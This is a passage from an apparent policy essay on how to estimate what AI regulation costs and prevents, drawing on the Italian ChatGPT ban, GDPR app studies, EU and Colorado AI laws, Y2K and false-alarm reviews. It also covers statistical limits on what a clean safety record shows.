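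A longer window captures slower effects, but it also leaves more time for something else to happen in Italy and not in France or Portugal. The two papers also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined counts of new projects, code changes and proposed changes. I wouldn't reduce the three estimates to a single number. A modest loss over four weeks is compatible with no visible loss in the first four days, but the disagreement about beginners remains unexplained. Programmers also rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, so none of the figures predicts how much output a similar ban would reduce today.

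The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns, not because of any of these estimates. The corrected version of the first estimate came more than a year later. None of the papers could show that the ban was overregulation, because none measured what Italians gained in privacy.

### Europe's missing apps

The Italian authority was enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies may use personal information. It became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. Four years later, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated what the law had cost users of mobile apps.

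"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, quarter by quarter, from 2016 to 2019. Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left the store around that time. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues could not use difference-in-differences because the world "lacks untreated regions". The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based, so it affected developers everywhere. Within a year, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared. The shares for apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Comparing the two groups gives an effect close to zero, which could mean that the GDPR drove out apps all over the world or that something else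 did.

As evidence for the first explanation, they cite the timing and the kinds of apps that vanished. Of the apps that asked for sensitive information such as contacts or location, 29.7 percent disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of the others. They also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. These developers are in the same position as the founder with her queue program, and a survey is one of the few ways to find them, though this one could not reach developers who had already left the business.

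In *Response*, published the same month, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected that Google had begun clearing out its store around the time of the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it removed many that did not. The number of apps also started falling too early for the GDPR to be the obvious cause. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the regulation took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps before the GDPR and another tenth afterwards.

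Google's clear-out also weakens the evidence about sensitive information, because Google was removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they doubt that anyone can separate its effect from that of Google's clear-out without removal data that only Google has.

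Their criticism weakens the estimate of disappearing apps more than the estimate of new ones, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. The drop in new apps also matters more to users, since the apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. But part of that drop may have come from a maturing market, and without an unaffected region for comparison, nobody can tell how large that part was.

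### What the missing apps were worth

The rule apparently stopped successful and unsuccessful apps in similar proportions. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of all new apps, and that the share of usage going to apps from the smaller, later generations fell by 45.3 percent. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly rule would mostly discourage the ones that few people wanted.

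How much users lose then depends on how easily they can replace one app with another. The model expresses this as a number σ (sigma) between 0 and 1, where 1 means that all apps are perfect substitutes. If a share s of the apps remains, users keep roughly

s^(1 − σ)

of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. With 47.2 percent of apps missing, s is 0.528. The estimate of σ was 0.36, so users keep about 0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66 of the surplus and lose about a third. The full model gives a loss of 32 percent. If apps were perfect substitutes, the same decline would cost users nothing, and if σ were 0 it would cost them 47 percent.

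The 32 percent is a long-run figure and depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused the entire decline in new apps. It also leaves out the benefits. After the regulation, 44 percent of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, down from 50 percent, though part of that decline had begun earlier. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that people may gain from privacy in ways their app choices do not show. They also cite studies by Aridor and colleagues (2020) and Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2021) in which companies could use data from fewer customers, but those customers became valuable enough to offset the loss.

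The EU kept the regulation despite the finding, which researchers still dispute. Kesler, one of the four economists, still listed the paper as a working paper in January 2026. The debate over its central claim has therefore lasted longer than the two years companies had to prepare for the law.

### AI models that arrive late

Companies release AI models in many countries, and the dates are public. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), is the most systematic attempt so far to compare them. Figueiredo (2026) reported in late June, in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, that the study covered 375 large language models and found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States.

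The data cover June 2018 to May 2026 and contain 68 delays and non-releases in the two places. The researchers attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the American company Anthropic, reached the EU 71 days late.

The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, so its law is similar to the EU's, but its rate of delays is different. GovAI attributes this to EU authorities enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied to language models. If so, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce by answering questions faster, without weakening the rule.

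The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. The finding is therefore very little help in estimating what the Act will cost, and it cannot explain why the EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties. The estimate for the GDPR came eight years after the rule took effect but only a few years after language models became popular products. By October 2026 that estimate was barely three months old, so it had hardly had time to change anything.

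News coverage makes delays look worse than GovAI's count does. Euronews (2025) wrote that major American technology products typically reach the EU three to five months late, and sometimes almost a year late. The article covered more than language models, which may explain part of the difference. Journalists also write about the products that Europeans are waiting for, whereas GovAI counted all models, including the large majority that arrived on time.

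A late release also suggests a loss but doesn't measure it. Someone who waits 71 days for a model may use a slightly weaker one in the meantime and lose almost nothing, or lose a contract. GovAI's count gives both cases the same weight.

### Estimates from people with a stake

Governments do not always estimate what their restrictions cost. The European Commission reviewed the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest online platforms, after three years of experience with the law. The 83-page review apparently contained no quantified assessment of costs and benefits (Euronews, 2026). Interested parties therefore produce many of the estimates.

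According to a survey by ACT, a trade association, small technology firms in the EU and UK lose an average of 94,000 to 322,000 euros a year because of delayed AI models and launches. Six in ten reported late access to frontier models, the most capable ones available. That is compatible with GovAI's 11 percent, since a firm could report late access even if only one model was late. The estimated losses are harder to accept, because each firm had to estimate what it would have earned with a product it did not have, and it was answering a group that campaigns on the issue.

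The same survey found that 91 percent of small American firms saved money with AI, compared with 85 percent in the EU and UK, and that the American firms saved more. These figures measure the gap after the rules but not before them. If European firms had always been slower to adopt new software, the gap would have existed without any regulation.

Opponents of AI laws in American states make a similar argument on a larger scale. They point out that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and that investors put 165 percent more venture capital into American startups than EU ones in 2023. They blame European regulation for much of the gap and expect strict state laws to do the same damage. The argument holds only if European rules caused much of the gap and the state laws resemble those rules. But American companies dominated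 the industry long before the GDPR, and many of the state laws only commission studies or ban specific uses such as fake pornography.

Some of these opponents also cite forecasts that AI will add between 2 and 10 percent to the world's output within a few years. Those forecasts cover everything AI might contribute. The cost of a law is only the part of that contribution it prevents, which the forecasts do not estimate. These opponents therefore identify a real kind of loss but do not measure it.

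Companies that blame regulators for a delay may be hiding an unfinished product or pressuring the government. Regulators have the opposite motive and can blame any delay on commercial decisions. GovAI's sorting of causes is therefore useful, though some cases must have required judgement.

### Losses that the comparison misses

Even a careful comparison is limited to things that exist and that someone has recorded. Kreitmeir and Raschky could only study people who had GitHub accounts. If a ban discourages someone from founding a software company or learning to program, no account shows a drop in activity. Janßen and colleagues came closer to measuring such losses by counting new apps, but the two-hundredth torch app adds as much to a count as the first app of a new kind. To value the missing apps, they had to assume that these would have been like the others.

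Small losses are hard to detect amid ordinary variation. In the larger Italian study, even with 36,000 programmers, a change in overall output had to reach about 6 percent before the researchers could distinguish it from chance. Suppose one rule halves a programmer's output for two days, while another reduces it by 2 percent for a year of 250 working days. The first causes a loss of one day's work and the second a loss of five, but only the first would show up in a study like this. Slow losses are also harder to attribute to a rule, because more other things change over a longer period.

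People who evade a rule also make its cost harder to measure. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their results as a lower bound, which is right for estimating how much ChatGPT was worth to programmers. An estimate of what the ban cost should include the effect of evasion, though, because evasion spared people some of the loss. It also caused some loss, and in 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky blamed the drop in releases on the time people spent looking for a way in. An estimate from a ban that was easy to evade is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a ban that is hard to evade.

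Researchers have no unaffected group to compare against when a rule applies everywhere at once. The GDPR came close to this, and an international limit on training large AI models would come closer if all the countries able to train them joined. Researchers would then have to extrapolate from earlier years, as Peltzman did for drugs, but AI has changed so quickly that their forecast could easily be wrong by more than the effect of the limit.

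## Telling a needless rule from one that works

Suppose the economist in the earlier example is right, and the ministry's trial requirement makes stroke patients wait eight minutes longer for a radiologist. The ministry now knows one harm its rule does, but not yet whether the rule is a mistake, because the trials may also have kept dozens of bad programs out of hospitals, and nobody can count the patients those programs would have hurt.

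A rule that works prevents the failures that would show it was needed. Suppose the neighbouring country finally makes suppliers re-test scan-reading software after every update. Suppliers know that a faulty update will fail, so they check their work before submitting it. Five years later every update has passed, and no patient has come to harm from a bad one. A hospital director questioning five years of fees cannot tell from her records whether the rule prevented harm or the updates would have been safe without it.

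| | The danger is real | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| **A rule is in force** | Costs and no harm, because the rule works | Costs and no harm, because there was nothing to prevent |
| **There is no rule** | No costs, and no harm until the danger strikes | No costs and no harm, ever |

A government sees only one row of this table, the one for the policy it chose, and wants to know which column it is in. With a rule in force, waiting alone doesn't help, because both columns can look the same for decades. Without a rule, the columns eventually differ, within weeks if the danger is a faulty update that kills quickly, and after some twenty years if it resembles asbestos. Few rules work perfectly, and the harm that still occurs gives some idea of how much a rule prevents, though a more effective rule leaves less of this evidence.

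People often call this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would have read the year as 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, at an estimated cost of about 300 billion dollars, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. The day passed with only minor problems. Governments encouraged much of this spending but did not require it, yet people have argued about it ever since the way they argue about rules.

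Critics of Y2K spending pointed to countries that had done little. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* named Russia, China and small African nations, and suggested that talk of a global con might be partly true. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the market research company IDC put worldwide overspending at 70 billion dollars. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) judged that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

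Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, replied that Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended far less on computers than the United States or Britain did. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that large corporations in Italy and Spain had done the work even though their governments were less active in public. Countries that started early had also helped the others and paid more because they went first.

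If the late starters used the early starters' solutions, their quiet New Year is weak evidence that the solutions were unnecessary. Peltzman's comparison with British drugs had the same weakness. But this argument does not justify all the spending. Quiggin recalled in *Y2K*, about 25 years later, that a short American report claiming success for the repairs also concluded that small businesses should have waited and fixed whatever broke. That is sensible advice for a shop, which notices a wrong invoice at once and can write a new one by hand, but it would have been poor advice for a bank.

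Whether the year-2000 repairs were worth their cost should have been easy to settle, because the danger had a known date, every country faced it on the same night, and countries had prepared to very different degrees. Yet almost nobody published serious research on the question, and Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Most dangers from AI don't even have a date by which they must either appear or be ruled out.

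Ozone protection shows how people can tell a rule that works from a needless one. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* records that critics in the 1990s listed the destruction of the ozone layer among environmental false alarms. But scientists could measure both the ozone and the chemicals that destroy it, so they didn't have to wait for skin cancers to find out whether the international ban on those chemicals was working. A rule against a slow danger is much easier to judge when people can measure a step between the cause and the harm.

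### Who complains about a rule

Without such measurements, officials mostly hear from the people the rule affects. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some of these people speak up much more than others.

Suppose a safety rule costs five AI developers 20 million dollars a year each, and spares ten million people an average of 15 dollars' worth of harm a year each. The annual benefits come to 150 million dollars and the costs to 100 million, so the rule is worth keeping. But each developer can profitably spend several million dollars fighting it, while each person it protects has little reason to defend it, because they stand to lose only 15 dollars a year and are protected whether or not they write to their representative.

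In the reverse case, a licensing rule keeps new companies out of the market. Five established developers each earn an extra 20 million dollars, while ten million people each lose the equivalent of 15 dollars because products they would have used never become available. The rule does more harm than good, but the officials who enforce it may hear only praise.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this logic in 1980, when he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A safety rule usually puts its costs on one industry and spreads its benefits across the public. Wilson thought such rules pass only when a campaigner or politician rouses the public, often after a scandal. The public's attention then moves on, but the companies still have to deal with the rule every day.

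AI developers are therefore quick to warn about costly rules. There are few of them, they employ lawyers who read draft laws, and they have to budget for a rule before it applies. But they warn about every costly rule, including the good ones. Their warnings also leave out losses that fall on people without lobbyists, such as the founder with her queue program. *The high price of regulating AI*, by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye in the Washington Examiner, makes this point against broad AI laws, whose costs he expects to fall on entrepreneurs and consumers "who cannot lobby their way around them".

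Consumer and civil rights organisations defend the scattered people who benefit from a rule. They are funded by donations and grants, so they can take up harms of only 15 dollars a person. But they are likely to object to almost any loosening of a protective rule, even if the rule did no good, so their objections are hard to interpret.

### How much a complaint proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rule is needless. Then developers complain about it. They would do so with a probability of 90 percent if the rule were needless and 80 percent if it were useful, since it costs them money in both cases. The chance that the rule is needless becomes

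(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43.

Out of 100 such rules, 84 would draw complaints, and 36 of those would be needless. Complaints about a rule therefore raise the official's estimate of the chance that it is needless only from 40 percent to 43 percent, which is little reason to act.

On the same figures, the official would learn more from silence. Of the 100 rules, 16 would draw no complaints, and 4 of those would be needless, so an official who hears no complaints about a rule should lower the estimated chance that it is needless from 40 to 25 percent.

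Counting complaints makes the estimate worse if the official ignores where they come from. Ten letters from companies with the same interest, some of them using the same trade association's draft, provide little more evidence than one. An official who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the estimate to 68 percent.

Now suppose a research institute with no stake in the matter studies a country that never had the rule and finds no extra harm there. The official thinks this finding would be 70 percent likely if the rule were needless and 20 percent likely if it were useful. Starting again from 40 percent,

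(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

The study is much stronger evidence than the complaints because its result depends much more on whether the rule is needless. Its finding is 3.5 times as likely if the rule is needless as if it works, while the complaints are only 1.125 times as likely. Adding the complaints to the study would raise the estimated probability that the rule is needless from 70 to 72 percent.

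Even a good study is weaker evidence if the harm is slow to appear. If it takes ten years, the institute would probably find nothing after three, even if the rule were useful. If the probability of finding nothing when the rule is useful is 60 percent rather than 20, the study raises the estimate only to 44 percent, about as far as the complaints did.

All these probabilities are invented, and an official could reasonably choose others. Complaints are better evidence that a rule is needless when they come from people who would normally defend it, because such people seldom complain about a useful rule. Some complaints also contain claims that can be checked. If a company writes that a rule requires a test that doesn't exist, an official can find out within days whether the test exists, so the company's motives no longer matter.

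### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Officials can start from a record of how often claims of overregulation have turned out to be right, instead of from an invented figure. Hansen and Tickner's review, which the European Environment Agency published, is one of the few attempts to compile such a record. It extends an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

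Their search of the literature and interviews with experts produced 88 cases that someone had described as needless action against a risk to health or the environment. They accepted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions:

1. Authorities suspected that an activity was risky and took measures against the risk.
2. Later evidence showed, with a confidence of at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

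They judged the evidence first by reviews from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national reviews, and by journal articles where neither existed. Their list sorts the cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Authorities never took measures | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
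| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The nitrite case shows how a rule that works can get a bad reputation. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978, instead of banning nitrites, American regulators lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Two critics later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. Neither they nor anyone else could see any cancers that the rule had prevented.

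Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They add that the effects of false alarms may be shorter-lived than those of missed dangers, because overregulation "can be quickly caught". Their four cases only partly support this. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never came, and in 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that returned in a mild form. One flu season and one harvest exposed these mistakes. But both measures were programmes rather than restrictions, and their predictions could be checked by a known date.

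The two real restrictions lasted much longer. From 1977 the United States required a warning on products containing saccharin, because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers slowly worked out that the mechanism does not seem to apply to people, and Congress dropped the warning only in 2000. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies found adverse effects, and approved no further irradiated foods until the early 1980s. Most proposed AI rules are more like these restrictions than like a vaccination campaign.

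The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of counting false alarms but objected to the criteria. He argued that the reviewers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Reviewers using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but stand by the general result.

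If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and authorities had taken measures in all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The definition also leaves out a common form of overregulation, because a very expensive rule against a small but real danger counts as a response to a real risk. And the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about, so it would not include a restriction whose victims never knew what they had lost, such as the one behind Peltzman's missing drugs.

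So the review does not establish what share of rules are needless, but it does show that public accusations of overreaction are a poor guide. Critics had confidently listed acid rain, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms, though all three are real. Hansen and Tickner also cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists in advance to deny any hazard that might be linked to their products, whether or not it was real. Where that happens, a useful rule is almost as certain to draw protests as a needless one.

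The review also differs from Klein and Tabarrok on what officials fear. Klein and Tabarrok described an FDA that preferred to say no. Hansen and Tickner describe agencies that would rather not acknowledge a danger, because the public would then expect them to act and the industry would attack them if they did. Both accounts could be right. A drug cannot be sold until an official approves it, so the safe choice for the official is to wait. A factory is already running when an agency begins to worry about its smoke, so the safe choice for the agency is to leave it alone. An AI regulator that issues licences would be in the FDA's position, and one that must build a case against a product already on sale would be in the position of Hansen and Tickner's agencies.

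### The EU postpones its AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and planned to apply it in stages. The strictest duties short of a ban cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Companies objected sooner. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The American government wanted looser rules too. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by the law and policy scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, reports that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the European Commission's decision to revise the Act. Civil society groups that had fought for the law, such as European Digital Rights and Access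 Now, warned that changing it under American pressure would expose Europeans to serious risks.

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 in areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

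The EU postponed the high-risk duties before anyone had seen their effects. No bank had changed its lending or treated applicants more fairly because of them. Companies had already paid part of the cost by preparing, but there were no benefits yet to weigh against it.

One can read this as early correction. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the change aims to reduce the regulatory burden and address "acknowledged implementation challenges". The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that were supposed to show companies how to comply. Anyone can check this, whatever a company's motives for mentioning it. The change also came while correction was still easy, as Collingridge recommended.

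Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser offer some support for this view. They consider the ability to revise AI rules crucial to good regulation, and they blame institutions for keeping rules after the evidence has changed. But they want revisions to follow from a better understanding of what is needed, and the high-risk duties had not yet produced a better understanding of their effects.

The other reading is that Europe gave in. The pressure came from companies that would have to pay for the duties and from a government defending its own industry, and both would have pressed just as hard against a useful rule. On this reading, the postponement rewards them for objecting loudly. It also delays evidence of whether the duties work. If the high-risk duties would have prevented unfair rejections, applicants will keep receiving them for another sixteen months, and few will know that software was involved.

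Both readings can be partly true, because the standards were late and there was political pressure. Late standards are a good reason to delay the duties, but they do not show that the duties are needless. If the EU were to cite the Omnibus in 2027 as a sign that the high-risk rules had gone too far, it would be treating a decision about when the rules apply as evidence about their effects.

### Colorado replaces a law that never applied

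Colorado went further than the EU. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, which required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 the legislators could agree only to delay it until the end of June 2026.

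Many in the technology industry warned that the law would make companies avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the law. On 14 May, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a narrower replacement. As a result, neither the industry's warning nor the claim that the original law would reduce discrimination was tested.

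Governor Polis's doubts deserve more weight than the industry's, since a politician who signs a law usually has reason to defend it. But he had them from the beginning, so they were a prediction like everyone else's. The replacement had broad support, which CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes as bipartisan. That support shows that legislators accepted the criticism, but not that the criticism was correct.

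Complaints are weak evidence that a rule is needless, as the response to Colorado's new, lighter law illustrates. The state's Department of Law wrote detailed rules for it, and in October the US Chamber of Commerce objected to those as well. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, acknowledged constructive changes by the department but argued that parts of the draft still went beyond the law and that some requirements were unworkable. On the same day, the consumer group EPIC and two allies urged the department to make the rules stronger, and an official could have predicted the direction of both letters.

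Crenshaw did make one request that would produce better evidence. He asked for a quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost, which he noted the department had not published. But he asked only about compliance costs to businesses. Without an estimate of the unfair decisions the rules prevent, the state would be in the same position as the ministry with its eight minutes.

The department adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may start later. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal court to block the law, and the state's attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court has ruled on that request. By the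 end of November, Colorado had spent two and a half years legislating on AI, and neither law had taken effect.

The replacement also changed what the state can find out. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the provisions the legislature dropped, including annual impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general within 90 days. Those provisions were expensive, but they would have produced records of how the systems treated different groups of people. Under the new law, a company that turns someone down with the help of AI must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. These rights let a rejected applicant discover a mistake in her own file, but not that the system rejects people like her twice as often as others, because finding that out requires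 comparing thousands of files.

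## How AI risk can stay hidden

Under Colorado's new law, an applicant rejected by a biased system will rarely discover the bias, but someone else could, because the system is running and its decisions are on file. Regulators who have allowed too much can usually examine what happened, while those who have blocked too much cannot.

A latent risk is a danger that already exists but has done no visible harm, and underregulation can leave one in place for a long time. People can miss such a risk even when they look for it. The danger may be too rare to have caused harm yet, or so slow that the people it affects are still healthy. People may take a near miss as proof that a system works, and a product may pass its tests but fail in use. In the worst case, the first clear sign of the danger is a loss that nobody can repair.

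### What a clean record allows

Suppose hospitals in the invented country with the lax rules have used the scan-reading program 1,000 times since its last update, and no patient has come to harm. The program could still be quite dangerous, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on the risk.

Assume that every use has the same chance p of causing harm and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses all go well is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

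(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 1,000 uses without harm put the upper bound on the chance of harm at 0.3 percent per use, at 95 percent confidence. If hospitals then scan another 100,000 patients, that record is compatible with harm to about 300 of them.

| Uses without harm | Upper bound per use | Harmful events this allows in the next 100,000 uses |
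|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent | 1 |

The record can rule out only dangers above the bound. The bound is not an estimate of the danger, which may be zero. Officials who know that similar programs have caused very little harm can reasonably expect the same here, but that expectation rests more on those programs than on the thousand clean scans.

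A clean safety record is most misleading when failures are rare and expensive. Suppose each use of an AI tool saves its owner 100 dollars, but one use in 1,000 does a million dollars of damage to other people. The average use then does 1,000 dollars of damage for a benefit of 100, so the tool badly needs regulation. Yet there is about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that the first 1,000 uses would all go well, and the government would see 100,000 dollars in savings, satisfied owners and no damage.

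"Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that hardly anyone predicts and that everyone can explain afterwards. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook such dangers, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

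One way to do this would be to use the upper bound instead of the observed rate. For the tool above, 0.3 percent of a million dollars is 3,000 dollars of possible damage per use. Each use is worth only 100 dollars, so the tool would fail the analysis. But a harmless tool with the same record would fail too. Its makers would need 30,000 uses without damage to bring the figure down to 100 dollars, and they could not collect them while the tool was off the market. Regulators therefore have to choose how much extra weight to give the worst case, and too much could lead to overregulation.

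### When the record stops applying

The rule of three holds only if the next uses resemble the past ones, and AI products break this condition in several ways.

Companies change their products, so earlier results may not apply to the current version. Suppose the supplier of the scan-reading program ships an update every month, and hospitals run 1,000 scans on each version. After a year without errors they have 12,000 scans, which would put an upper bound of 0.025 percent on the error rate if the program had stayed the same. Strictly, though, only the last 1,000 scans concern the version now in use, so the bound is still 0.3 percent. A small update may justify counting some of the older scans, but the hospitals would have to know that it was small in the respects that matter. This is hard to know, since a supplier that understood its program that well could have caught a faulty update before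 shipping it.

A risk can stay hidden until people start using an AI system in ways its developers did not expect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Even a million short conversations without a failure would not have shown how often the chatbot would fail in long ones.

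The uses may also not be independent. If a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, the 1,000 clean runs may provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is then nearer 6 percent than 0.3 percent. The calculation does not hold for attackers, because they search for an input that makes a system fail and then repeat it. A failure that an ordinary user would meet once in a million attempts can happen every time an attacker tries.

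A new model may be able to do things that its predecessors could not. Kolt describes a model that went from failing completely on logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly, merely because its developers trained it for longer. He points out that people observe only the abilities they test for, so other abilities, and the risks that come with them, can go undetected. Any harmless behaviour recorded before such a jump came from a system that could do less harm.

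### Harm that arrives late

If a product will make someone ill in fifteen years, their use of it is counted as harmless today. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) gives the example of leaded petrol. Lead solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have shown what it did to people, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, so in effect it was tested on the public.

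American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year, several workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and the Surgeon General called a conference. A committee then examined about 250 drivers, garage workers and others over a few months. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer experience might reveal slower and less obvious diseases. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. By then the government had begun to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The government ended sales for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after they began. Algeria, the last country to stop, did so in 2021.

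Leaded petrol is a weaker example of an invisible danger than Wentworth suggests, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and some scientists objected in 1925 to putting it in petrol. But they lacked proof that small amounts harmed ordinary people. Much of the research that followed came from Kehoe, whose mistaken safety limit prevailed for so long. Even an open-minded agency would have had to wait for proof, because a child who loses a few points of intelligence does not look ill, and no parent or teacher can know how she would have done without the lead.

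Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in social media, whose recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI. Critics have blamed these algorithms for many social problems, but the research is still inconclusive, and regulators have been slow to act. After a road accident, by contrast, people can usually trace the harm to the vehicle, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

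### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It should be an especially useful warning to regulators because it reveals a danger before anyone is harmed. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to find near misses reassuring instead.

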